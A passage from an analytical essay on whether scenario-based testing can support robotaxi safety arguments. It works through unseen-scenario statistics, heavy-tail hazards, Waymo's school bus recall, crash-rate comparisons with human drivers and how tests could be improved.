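1. Sort the logged events into types and count how often each occurs.
2. Add one imaginary type that nobody has seen, with an assumed probability, and scale the others down to make room.
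3. Have a computer draw events at random until every type has appeared, and repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws that completes the set in 95 percent of the repetitions.

If the developer has logged more events than that without finding such a type, it can stop. With an imaginary type at 1 in 1,000, the threshold was 2,991 events for 15 known types and 3,001 for 45. Both are almost exactly the 3,000 that the 3/p rule gives, because the imaginary type was much rarer than the known ones and took longest to appear. In another example, some known types were as rare as 1 in 10,000, and the threshold rose to 46,007. Hauer and colleagues invented three of their four distributions and took the fourth from real driving data that others had sorted into six types.

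Roßberg and colleagues, from Audi and a technical university in Ingolstadt, applied the method to drone recordings of German highways. Each scenario lasted three seconds and contained a vehicle and up to eight nearby vehicles. A neural network sorted 9,841 of them into 64, 128 or 253 categories.

| Categories | Observations needed if the new type is 1 in 1,000 | If it is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
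| 64 | 3,853 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 296,292 |

For a new type at 1 in 1,000, the 9,841 recordings are enough with 64 categories but not with 128, so whether the data count as complete depends on how many categories the engineers asked for. Roßberg and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier finding that the number of types makes no difference. The two results are compatible, though, because finer categories are rarer and the rarest one determines how much data is needed. The jump to 29,986 is close to what the 3/p rule gives if one of the 128 categories held a single recording (3 × 9,841 = 29,523).

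If a log of n events includes a type that occurred once, the method sets that type's probability at 1/n and requires about 3n events. Any such log therefore fails, even though the developer already knows about that type and doesn't need to find it again.

The highway figures are also approximate. The full calculation would have needed trillions of simulation runs, so the team stopped at 100,000. The team also balanced the data to include similar numbers of left lane changes, right lane changes and vehicles staying in lane, so their frequencies don't match those in real traffic. More seriously, the network assigns every scenario to the nearest existing category, so it will never identify a new type. It also receives only positions and speeds, so a pickup on a tow truck would look like two cars driving very close together.

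Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of the imaginary type is hard to choose, and that more data from flat country will not reveal what happens in the mountains. But they go too far when they conclude from 50,000 events that, with 99 percent probability, no new type as common as 1 in 10,000 exists. The calculation shows that such a type, if it existed, would very probably have turned up. The probability that one exists also depends on how likely that was before anyone collected data.

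### The Good–Turing estimate

A developer may care less about any single missing type than about all of them together. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on this problem while breaking codes in the Second World War. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, explain it with an urn of colored balls: after drawing some of them, what is the probability that the next ball has a color nobody has drawn yet? The Good–Turing estimate is

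unseen share ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of observations

Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2026), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, derive the estimate by leaving out one observation at a time. They remove each event from the log in turn and check whether its type still appears among the rest. The type is missing only if that event was its sole example. The fraction of events whose type is missing estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new type.

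Suppose a developer has logged 10,000 events, and 40 types occurred exactly once. The unseen share is 40 / 10,000 = 0.4 percent, or one event in 250. At one event per 100 miles, a vehicle would meet an event of an unseen type every 25,000 miles. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would meet 80 such events a week. The number of new types would be somewhat lower, because some would occur more than once.

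The estimate requires no assumption about how many types exist, but 10,000 events is a small sample for estimating such a small share. Chatterjee and colleagues cite a general guarantee that the mean squared error is at most 1/n, where n is the number of events. With 10,000 events, that allows a typical error of one percentage point, more than twice the estimate itself. The real error is usually much smaller. If another 20 types occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95 percent range of about 0.2 to 0.6 percent, or 40 to 120 encounters a week. Lee and Böhme found estimators with a mean squared error about 20 percent lower, which would narrow the range by only about a tenth.

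A bigger problem is that road events are not independent. Suppose 60 other types occurred several times each, but all on one day, for example during a single storm. The formula counts them as familiar, although the fleet has encountered each on only one occasion. Counting each cluster as one event raises the number of types seen once to 100 and the unseen share to about 1 percent.

The next event must also come from the same mix as the earlier ones. A log from city streets is weak evidence about freeways. Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list message, that any change in the operating environment may invalidate previous experience.

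### Finer categories raise the unseen share

The answer depends on how the developer defines a type. Suppose the engineers start recording whether it was dark and whether the road was wet, which splits each type into as many as four. If 300 of the finer types now occur exactly once, the unseen share rises from 0.4 to 3 percent, and the fleet has 600 encounters of unseen types a week instead of 80, even though nothing on the road has changed.

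Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh measured this effect in *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) using data from body-worn movement sensors. They calculated the share of data in states with fewer than a chosen number of examples. That share grew when they divided the same 1,533 recordings more finely, going from 14 activities to 44 and then 78 states by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. In another data set with still finer states, 95 percent of the data fell into states with fewer than five examples. The figure was the same for hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. Pal and colleagues take the match as evidence of a general problem in machine learning, but almost any data set will reach 95 percent if divided finely enough.

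For driving, the response test limits how finely situations need to be divided into types. If 250 of the 300 rare types call for the same driving as a type the developer has already seen, only 50 count as new, and the unseen share is 0.5 percent. Because the test does not measure what is hard for the software, a developer who wants to support premise 2 should report the unseen share for both coarse and fine categories. Waymo could calculate both shares from its logs, but outsiders cannot.

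### Rare situations can cause much of the harm

Premise 2 also requires that unseen situations are not unusually severe. In the example, the fleet logs 20,000 events a week, including 80 of unseen types. Suppose it crashes in one of every 100,000 familiar events and one of every 1,000 unseen ones. Familiar events then cause 0.2 crashes a week and unseen ones cause 0.08, so 0.4 percent of events cause 29 percent of the crashes. If the fleet crashes in one of every 100 unseen events, those events cause 80 percent of the crashes.

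Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. The odds of winning the Powerball grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so someone who studied a million tickets would probably not find a winner and would misjudge what the tickets pay. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that ISO 21448 requires developers to consider whether a condition that triggers a failure tends to occur in scenarios where the failure can do harm. Deep water on a road, for example, often comes with poor visibility and with ambulances trying to get through.

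Pal and colleagues suggest multiplying each poorly covered state by a weight for its consequences. This works for states with few examples, but nobody can assign a weight to a type of situation they haven't thought of.

The unseen share doesn't have to be zero, however. If the fleet encounters an unseen type once every 25,000 miles, it has 4,000 such encounters in 100 million miles. If the developer accepts at most one death from them over that distance, at most one encounter in 4,000 can be fatal. To show this with 95 percent confidence, by the 3/p rule, the developer needs 12,000 such encounters without a death, or 300 million miles of driving. A vehicle that usually slows down when something looks odd might keep deaths that rare.

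### Koopman's heavy tail

Fixing failures one by one may not reduce the danger much. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman imagines two vehicles that each have one unsafe surprise every million miles. The first has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, its engineers have seen each kind about ten times and, with luck, fixed them all. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. After a billion miles, its engineers have seen only 1 percent of them, and fixing those lengthens the distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

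In the second pattern, which statisticians call a heavy tail, a great many rare events together make up a large share of the total.

| | One hazard | 1,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| How often each occurs | Once in a million miles | Once in a billion miles |
| Surprises before any fix | One per million miles | One per million miles |
| Distance for a 95 percent chance of meeting a given hazard | 3 million miles | 3 billion miles |
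| Surprises after fixing one hazard | None | One per 1.001 million miles |

To halve the risk from the 1,000 hazards, the fleet would have to drive 693 million miles, with each hazard fixed perfectly the first time it appeared. At 2 million miles a week, that would take almost seven years. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough unknown hazards may cost too much, even if all the evidence on known hazards suggests the vehicle is safe enough to deploy.

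Nobody has shown that robotaxi hazards follow this pattern, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. A developer can test for it by checking whether its failures repeat. Ten dangerous surprises of the same kind suggest a few common hazards rather than the long list that ten different ones would suggest. Many of the failures in the public record did repeat, including those with the chains and gates, but recalls are more likely to cover failures that repeat.

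Much depends on how many hazards each fix covers. Suppose the 1,000 hazards belong to 20 families of 50, and fixing one hazard fixes its whole family. Each family then appears once in 20 million miles, and the fleet has a 95 percent chance of meeting a given family within seven months. A fix that makes the software rely on a towed object's actual position could also cover towed boats and garden sheds, while a new category for pickups towed backwards would cover little else. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) says that generalizing from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help but probably won't be enough.

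### Generating scenarios nobody has recorded

One reply is to have computers generate the missing scenarios. A generator that combines elements at random weakens Koopman's 2018 objection that simulation tests only what engineers have thought of. Fifty ordinary elements form about 2.1 million groups of five. If each group takes a minute to simulate, a thousand computers can run them all in a day and a half. Waymo's 2026 simulator, which builds scenes from written prompts, can also add elements that Waymo's fleet has never recorded.

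Generated scenarios also help with what Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe as the "pesticide paradox". When engineers fix bugs until the software passes a set of tests, the software is free only of the bugs those tests can find. A generator can supply a new set of tests for each version.

Someone has to decide what the vehicle should do in each combination, which is harder than running the scenarios because nobody can review 2.1 million of them. An automatic check for contact will catch a vehicle that hits a worker holding a stop sign, but not one that stops and then drives past before the worker turns the sign. Birkemeyer and colleagues concluded that the generation techniques published before 2023 did not meet ISO 21448's requirements, and that most of the work focused on moving objects such as vehicles and pedestrians. Waymo's simulator is newer and more flexible, but its ability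 to generate a realistic elephant doesn't show that its scenes include what the fleet will meet next.

Generated scenarios also can't be used to estimate the unseen share, because the generator determines how often each type appears. A developer could test their value by freezing the enlarged catalog and counting how many of the next month's road events have no match. If the figure fell from 4 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, the generated scenarios would have covered three quarters of the previously unmatched events.

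### Avoiding collisions without naming the object

A vehicle doesn't need to identify an object to avoid hitting it. In a 2018 talk, Koopman recommended a related design in which a complex "doer" drives and a simpler "checker" starts a safety response when the vehicle is about to leave a region known to be safe. A rule against hitting any solid object would have helped in some of the five unmodeled situations.

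| Unmodeled situation | Would the rule have helped? |
|---|---|
| Uber, pedestrian away from a crosswalk | Probably, if the software had used her observed movement whatever it thought she was |
| Cruise, pedestrian thrown into the lane | Yes, with immediate braking, but Cruise had such a rule and applied it late |
| Waymo, towed pickup | Probably, if the software had relied on the pickup's measured position |
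| Waymo, power outage | No, because the vehicles were standing still |
| Waymo, traffic break | No, because the shoulder was free and the right response was to stay behind the patrol car |

This is the strongest reply for collisions because it covers objects nobody has listed. It makes premise 2 easier to defend by reducing the harm from unseen types, even if their share stays the same. But it doesn't help when the vehicle has to obey an instruction or keep out of the way.

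A checker also depends on perception. It cannot stop a vehicle from hitting a chain that the lidar has missed, and if it brakes for every plastic bag, engineers will be tempted to make it less sensitive. Koopman's slides propose the checker for planning and control but put question marks beside perception based on machine learning.

### Asking a person for help

Companies also rely on remote assistants for situations the software cannot handle. According to Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the vehicle must know when to ask for help, and the assistant must understand the scene, have the time and controls to resolve it, and avoid serious mistakes. Koopman considers knowing when to ask a huge technical challenge, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

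Suppose there are 80 unfamiliar encounters a week, which would not overload anyone. If the vehicle detects that something is wrong in 80 percent of them, can wait safely in 75 percent of those, and then receives the right answer 98 percent of the time, about 47 encounters a week end with useful help (80 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.98) and 33 do not.

Time often limits remote assistance most. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complex scene. In 20 seconds, a vehicle at 13 m/s travels 260 meters. Remote assistance therefore suits a blocked street where the vehicle can stop and wait, but it could not have helped the woman who was thrown into the Cruise vehicle's lane less than a second before impact. When many vehicles need help at once, as in the San Francisco outage, there can be too few assistants to respond quickly.

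### Learning from near misses

If developers can't remove every surprise in advance, they can look for unusual situations and near misses and try to respond before a similar one causes a loss. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes a safety argument based on this approach.

A company can fix far more hazards by investigating every dangerous surprise than by acting only after injuries. If there are 1,000 hazards and each occurs once in a billion miles, a fleet driving 2 million miles a week meets two a week on average. If one in 100 of these encounters injures someone, a company that acts only after injuries would fix about one hazard a year, or 0.1 percent of the list. A company that investigates every surprise would fix about 100 a year, or 10 percent. The second company would still have about one injury in the first year, because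 with hazards this rare nearly every encounter is the first of its kind.

Koopman and colleagues add that such an argument must address edge cases that affect several vehicles together, as the towed pickup did. Keeping other vehicles away from the scene would work faster than a software update, but it would not help in an outage like the one in San Francisco.

Monitoring also depends on recognizing that something unexpected happened. If a vehicle mistakes a construction worker's stop sign for a fixed one, stops briefly and drives on without meeting anyone, its log shows an ordinary stop.

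## What badly handled known situations do to a coverage argument

Thirteen of the 18 failures happened in situations that the developer had probably modeled or identified. They count against the last three premises of the coverage argument, which are that simulated results hold on the road, that the score tracks real harm, and that the results apply to the software the cars now run. Adding scenarios to the catalog does not fix any of these three premises.

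### More tests with the same flaw

Suppose a robotaxi misses a school bus's flashing lights in 2 percent of real encounters because a low sun washes them out, but the simulator always shows the lights clearly. The vehicle passes every simulated test. After 100 tests, the 3/p rule puts the failure rate below 3 percent with 95 percent confidence, which is correct. After 10,000 tests, it puts the rate below 0.03 percent, less than a sixtieth of the real rate. The extra tests make the engineers more confident in a false result because they reduce errors due to chance but don't correct for the missing glare.

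The same applies to the people who assist the vehicle. In Austin, a remote assistant wrongly answered "No," which led a Waymo vehicle to pass a school bus. If simulated assistants always answer correctly, adding more school bus scenarios will not reproduce that error. The developer has to measure how often real assistants make mistakes and build that rate into the simulation.

Scoring scenarios badly can make a larger catalog misleading. Waymo reported that its school bus defect caused no collisions, and that the sensors for detecting pedestrians kept working while its vehicles drove past. If a test only checks for contact, nearly all of these encounters count as passes, so adding another thousand would raise the overall pass rate. Yet WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that the Austin school district described one vehicle passing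 a bus "while the student was still in the road". Koopman counted 24 violations in Austin, and even with no collisions among them, that sample only rules out a collision rate above about 12 percent.

A test result applies only to the software version tested. A larger scenario catalog gives engineers more tests to rerun after an update, but this helps only if they rerun them and the tests can detect any fault the update introduced.

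### Three thousand school buses

A developer that has fixed a fault needs evidence that the fix works on the road. Suppose Waymo wants to show with 95 percent confidence that its vehicles mishandle fewer than 1 in 1,000 school bus encounters. By the 3/p rule, it needs about 3,000 encounters without an error (0.999^3,000 is about 5 percent). With one error, it needs about 4,700 encounters in total, and with two, about 6,300.

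The software also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If it fails on average once in 3,000 encounters, it has only a 37 percent chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. If it fails once in 10,000, the chance is 74 percent.

Waymo has not published how often its vehicles encounter school buses that are loading. If each of the 3,067 vehicles in the recall encountered one every ten school days, the fleet would have about 300 encounters a day and would reach 3,000 in two school weeks. At the same rate, the 200 or so vehicles in Austin would need 150 school days, most of a school year.

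A target of one violation per 1,000 encounters is still lenient, because at 300 encounters a day it allows 54 violations in a 180-day school year. To show that the fleet would commit no more than about five a year, Waymo would need 30,000 encounters without a violation, which would take 100 school days.

The mix of encounters matters too. Suppose a tenth of them involve a bus on the other side of an undivided road, and the software gets 1 in 100 of those wrong but handles all others correctly. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 1,000. To show that the rate for oncoming buses is also below 1 in 1,000, Waymo would need 3,000 encounters with them, and so about 30,000 encounters in total.

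Waymo began installing its school bus fix six days after deciding to release it, "following successful validation". It does not describe the validation in its recall report. Even if validation began before that decision, Waymo probably relied largely on simulation and recorded encounters, since the new version had not yet driven without a human in the car. Such tests could show that the software no longer drove off to make way for a bus, but they were less suited to finding cases where a vehicle misread the bus's lights, especially if the simulated lights were easier to see than real ones.

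The same arithmetic applies to Waymo's statement in The Straits Times that it had received no citations since March 2026. At 300 encounters a day, the roughly 110 school days in that period would include about 33,000 encounters. If every violation led to a citation, the error rate would be below 1 in 11,000, which would be a good result. If only one violation in ten did, the rate could be as high as 1 in 1,100.

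### When an update reopens the question

Those 33,000 encounters may also have involved several software versions. Waymo can combine them only if the changes between versions did not affect how its vehicles behave around school buses, and that is hard to know in advance. The August 2025 release changed how the software predicts the intentions of other road users, and an engineer might not have expected that to affect how a vehicle responds to a stopped bus.

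Collecting all the evidence again after every update would be impractical. If Waymo released new software every six weeks, its Austin fleet would have only about 600 encounters with each version. A more practical approach is to run the old and new versions on the same recorded encounters and review every case in which they act differently. If they differ in 40 of 3,000 encounters, engineers can review all 40, and the other 2,960 still provide some evidence about the new version.

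This works fairly well for a stopped school bus, because the bus stays where it is whatever the robotaxi does. It works less well for a cut-in, because a recording cannot show how the other driver would have reacted if the robotaxi had braked earlier. The method also misses any error that both versions make.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo can also cite evidence that does not depend on its catalog. Through June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

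| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The Waymo figures come from the crash reports it has to file with NHTSA, and the human figures from police reports and state mileage data. Both count crashes regardless of fault. Waymo weights the human figures toward the parts of each city where its vehicles drive most, and adjusts human injury crashes upward because about 32 percent of them are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo would still have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes.

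The difference in serious injuries is based on few events, about 3 for Waymo against an expected 58. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent, which is large even at the lower end. The earlier peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method on 56.7 million miles, and Waymo publishes the data so others can check its results.

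An independent study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar conclusion from about 50 million miles. Waymo vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles of the kind people typically report to the police, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small.

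Automatic emergency braking can explain only part of the gap between Waymo's crash rate and that of human drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics think the result mainly shows the value of such braking, because Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. By Waymo's figures, emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which make up a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent about one crash in eight. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles also found that Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than recent car models with human drivers.

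The comparison has limits that matter more for the coverage argument. It leaves out freeways, so it provides no evidence about the conditions in which Waymo vehicles drove into closed lanes. The fleet has not driven enough miles to produce a separate result for deaths. The comparison also covers all drivers, including drunk ones. Waymo would like a comparison with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

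The comparison also combines every software version Waymo has used. Koopman objects that most of the company's miles are weak evidence about its current software. Waymo replies that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes for reliable results. Both points are fair. The fleet drives about 16 million miles in eight weeks, roughly the time the faulty August release was in wide use. At Waymo's average rate, the expected number of serious injury crashes over that distance is 0.18. A release ten times as dangerous would be expected to have 1.8, and would still have a 17 percent chance of having none. Counting all injury crashes, including minor ones, would reveal a problem sooner, since Waymo's average rate implies about 11 in eight weeks. But neither count would reveal vehicles that pass school buses without hitting anyone.

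### Two standards for the same fleet

When an Austin television station asked about the latest school bus violation, Waymo answered that its vehicles had 12 times fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than human drivers. Koopman rejects that kind of answer. Even a good driver gets a ticket for passing a stopped school bus, and he holds that a robotaxi should be at least as safe in any specific situation as a careful and competent human driver would be.

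Both standards have official counterparts. Cieslik and colleagues describe the growing use of a "positive risk balance", which requires a vehicle to do better than human driving in a statistical comparison. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping instead uses a model of a competent and careful driver to decide which collisions in a given scenario were preventable.

A robotaxi can pass one standard and fail the other. Suppose human drivers cause 377 injury crashes over 100 million miles, one of them at a stopped school bus, while robotaxis cause 67 over the same distance, three of them at stopped school buses. The totals match Waymo's published rates, but the school bus figures are invented.

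| Injury crashes per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Robotaxis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At stopped school buses | 1 | 3 | Three times as many |
| Everywhere else | 376 | 64 | −83% |
| Total | 377 | 67 | −82% |

If the robotaxis caused 30 crashes at school buses instead of three, their total would rise to 94, still 75 percent below the human figure. The overall standard therefore can't detect even a severe problem in a rare situation.

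The overall standard is better for deciding whether a city should allow robotaxis at all. In the example, if people made the same trips in ordinary cars, a ban would prevent three injury crashes around school buses but add 313 others. Koopman's standard, applied literally, could lead to that ban, since few drivers of any kind are the best in every situation.

But a company can usually find an option between banning its robotaxis and accepting their worst behavior. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving for about eight hours on each school day. School days make up about half the year, so the pause would cover 17 percent of all hours. If trips were spread evenly across those hours and passengers switched to human drivers, about 52 of the 310 injury crashes that robotaxis avoid would happen after all, while the pause would prevent two or three at school buses. Making every robotaxi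 wait behind any stopped school bus would prevent most of the same harm and give up much less of the safety benefit. These figures depend on invented numbers, but they show why a narrow restriction can be better than either a shutdown or no change.

Koopman's standard is more convincing in his narrower version, which covers clear-cut situations that a reasonable driver can easily control, such as stopping for a school bus. The children at the bus also bear the risk of a violation without benefiting from fewer crashes elsewhere.

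Waymo sometimes uses a standard between the two, comparing its vehicles with average rather than careful drivers in a specific situation. Before deciding on December 2, 2025, to issue a recall, its Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and the company later claimed to do better. On East Oltorf Street in Austin, five human drivers passed the same school bus as the Waymo vehicle, according to the NTSB. The robotaxi did no worse than those drivers, but a careful driver would have remained stopped.

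The low rate of repeat school bus tickets in Austin is poor evidence for Koopman's further claim that human drivers learn better. About 98 percent of those ticketed in one semester did not get a second ticket, but he estimates that only about 1 percent of drivers there commit a recorded violation at all. Nearly all ticketed drivers would therefore avoid a second ticket even if the first taught them nothing.

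### Has Waymo's safety argument collapsed?

Koopman calls the school bus failures "a collapse of Waymo's safety argument". His main reason is that Waymo's testing missed the problem in the original release and again in two attempted fixes. By Waymo's account there was only one fix, because the recall filed in December named the November update as its remedy. Even one failed fix is a serious problem, because Waymo had validated it and its vehicles still passed school buses.

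Waymo presents the recall as a sign that its process works. "Holding the highest safety standards means recognizing when our behavior should be better," the company said in a statement quoted in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025). Waymo's chronology offers some support, because its field monitoring detected the first known event and its Field Safety Committee approved an early release of the fix. Koopman counters that Waymo acted only under public pressure. NHTSA opened its investigation on October 17, between the detection and the approval, so the dates fit either explanation.

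Even if Waymo's account is right, a successful recall is evidence that the company can find and correct problems after release, whereas the coverage argument is that tests find them before release. Every recall for a known situation counts against that argument, however well the company handles the recall.

Waymo makes a similar distinction on its website. It says that its crash comparison is not meant to establish what is "safe enough", and that it decides this through its safety framework and safety case before each release. By that reasoning, the low pedestrian injury rate doesn't show whether the August release should have gone out.

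The claim that Waymo's pre-release tests reliably catch serious errors in familiar situations has collapsed, but "collapse" is too strong a word for the safety case of the fleet as a whole. The crash record does not depend on the scenario catalog, and it remains strong evidence that the vehicles have injured fewer people on city streets than human drivers would have. It is weaker evidence about freeways and software not yet released, where a sound coverage argument would be most useful.

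### Repairing the tests

A school bus test should fail a vehicle that breaks the rule, whether or not it hits anyone. The test should run until the bus has switched off its signals, so that a vehicle that stops but drives on while they are still flashing also fails. Engineers also need to write down the exceptions, such as a police officer waving traffic through, and to fail vehicles that keep waiting after the bus has left.

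Requiring a minimum pass rate in each class of scenario would have stopped the release in the 10,000-test example, where the software failed half the tests in one small class. If a developer requires a pass rate above 99 percent in every class, about 300 random tests per class without a failure would show this with 95 percent confidence. But with many classes, even software that exceeds the required rate will have failures in some of them. If there are 500 classes and the software fails once in 1,000 tests in each, about 130 classes will have at least one failure in 300 tests.

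More tests solve this. With 1,000 tests per class and up to four failures allowed, the statistical evidence is about as strong, but only about two of the 500 classes would exceed that limit by chance. Engineers should still examine each permitted failure, because four failures with the same cause are more worrying than four unrelated ones.

Regression tests should run before every release, even those that seem unrelated to the behavior being tested. The tests should include every past failure on the road, with variations, since software can pass an exact copy of an old incident and fail a slightly different one. For school buses, the variations could include side streets, oncoming lanes, faint lights and a remote assistant who gives a wrong answer.

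Waymo may already do some of this. Its collision tests require a minimum result in each of 35 groups, and it publishes little about its other acceptance criteria.

### Leaving a situation to others

Until a developer has enough evidence that a fix works, it can keep its vehicles away from the situation, as Waymo did with freeways and flood-prone roads. NHTSA's letters on construction zones and flooded roads both list such restrictions as interim measures.

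Koopman thinks Waymo should have removed stopped school buses from its operational design domain early in the series of violations. Its vehicles would then have avoided these buses where possible and shut down safely if they met one. Buses are harder to avoid than freeways because they move, but school districts publish their stops with estimated times, and Koopman notes that Austin's district has had a bus tracking app since 2016. Waymo could therefore have planned many of its routes around the buses.

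Removing a situation from the vehicle's operating domain narrows the coverage argument and makes it easier to defend. The developer no longer claims that its tests show safe driving around school buses, only in the situations that remain. It still has to show that the vehicle can recognize the limits of the new domain. A vehicle that avoids all stopped school buses has to detect the bus but not read its lights, which is probably an easier task.

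### Indicators that test the safety case

UL 4600, a US safety-case standard for automated vehicles, calls for developers to track safety performance indicators. Cieslik and colleagues explain that the manufacturer should have a strategy for collecting and evaluating such metrics and improving on the results. They describe the safety case as a living document that changes over the vehicle's life.

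An indicator of this kind is most useful when it tests a specific claim. For example, if a claim in the safety case is that fewer than 1 in 1,000 school bus encounters go wrong, the indicator is violations divided by encounters. A rate above the limit would show that the claim is probably false, even if nobody has been hurt, whereas the total number of crashes would not.

Suppose the fleet has 1,500 school bus encounters a week. At the claimed limit, it would commit 1.5 violations a week on average. If the developer set an alarm at five violations a week, chance alone would trigger it less than once a school year. If a new release raised the error rate to 1 in 100, the fleet would commit about 15 violations a week, and the alarm would almost certainly go off in the first week.

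The alarm depends on how well the company can count violations. A vehicle that mistakes flashing lights for inactive ones may log the encounter as an ordinary pass and leave the violation uncounted. Cameras on school buses provide an independent check. If they record 20 violations in a month and the company's logs contain 15 of them, the logs are missing about a quarter, and the company should adjust its indicator and find out why the logs missed them.

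### What regulators have asked for

The UN regulation on automated lane keeping is close to Koopman's standard, but its ban covers only foreseeable and preventable collisions. A vehicle that breaks a traffic rule without hitting anyone could still comply with that ban.

Cieslik and colleagues describe the broader UN and European work as of 2022. One UN group had decided not to prescribe particular maneuvers or values, because more than one behavior can be safe and detailed rules might hold back the technology. Another had written guidance that combined tests and audits of the company's engineering with feedback from vehicles in service. The European Commission's draft approval rules, adopted in August 2022, divided scenarios into nominal, critical and failure scenarios. Regulators had largely agreed on what to examine, but not on how a company should argue that its vehicle was safe enough.

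The U.S. federal reporting order does not cover violations without a crash or the miles driven. IIHS could therefore calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage, according to ConsumerAffairs. IIHS president David Harkey warned that the current system is not good enough to keep monitoring robotaxis as they expand on a large scale, Infobae reports. For known situations, regulators would need the number of encounters as well as mileage, and NHTSA had to request that number from Waymo during its school bus investigation.

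### Choosing the classes

Requiring a minimum result in each class of situation again raises the problem of how finely to define the classes. A developer can hide poor results at school buses by combining them with results at city buses, where a driver may usually pass. A critic can divide the data until some class looks bad. If a robotaxi and a careful driver were equally safe in each of 500 classes, the robotaxi would still look significantly worse in about 25 of them by chance, using a one-sided test at the usual 5 percent level.

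De Gelder and Op den Camp describe two ways to define preventable collisions. They can ask how often a skilled driver avoids a crash across a whole category, such as all cut-ins, or in one scenario with fixed speeds and distances. They consider the second approach closer to the UN regulation. Suppose a skilled driver avoids 95 percent of crashes across all dangerous cut-ins and a robotaxi avoids 97 percent, but in cut-ins at 8 meters the driver avoids 90 percent and the robotaxi only 50 percent. A comparison across the whole category would not show how much worse the robotaxi does at 8 meters.

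The response test is a reasonable starting point for defining the classes, since it separates school buses from city buses but not yellow buses from white ones. Many of the classes come from traffic law, since each rule a driver must follow can have its own class. The developer should settle the list before it sees the results, and regulators or school districts could add classes.

This does not catch conditions that are hard only for the software, such as bus lights against a low sun. To find these, engineers can look for clusters among the failures and make each cluster a new class. They then need fresh tests, because a class built around known failures will always show a high failure rate on the old ones.

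Known failures are still easier to handle in a coverage argument than unmodeled situations. A developer only needs a separate class for a known failure to keep it from being hidden in an average, whereas estimating the share of situations it hasn't seen requires a complete way of sorting everything its vehicles might meet. By the time of the January violation in Austin, Waymo had ample reason to have a separate class for school buses.
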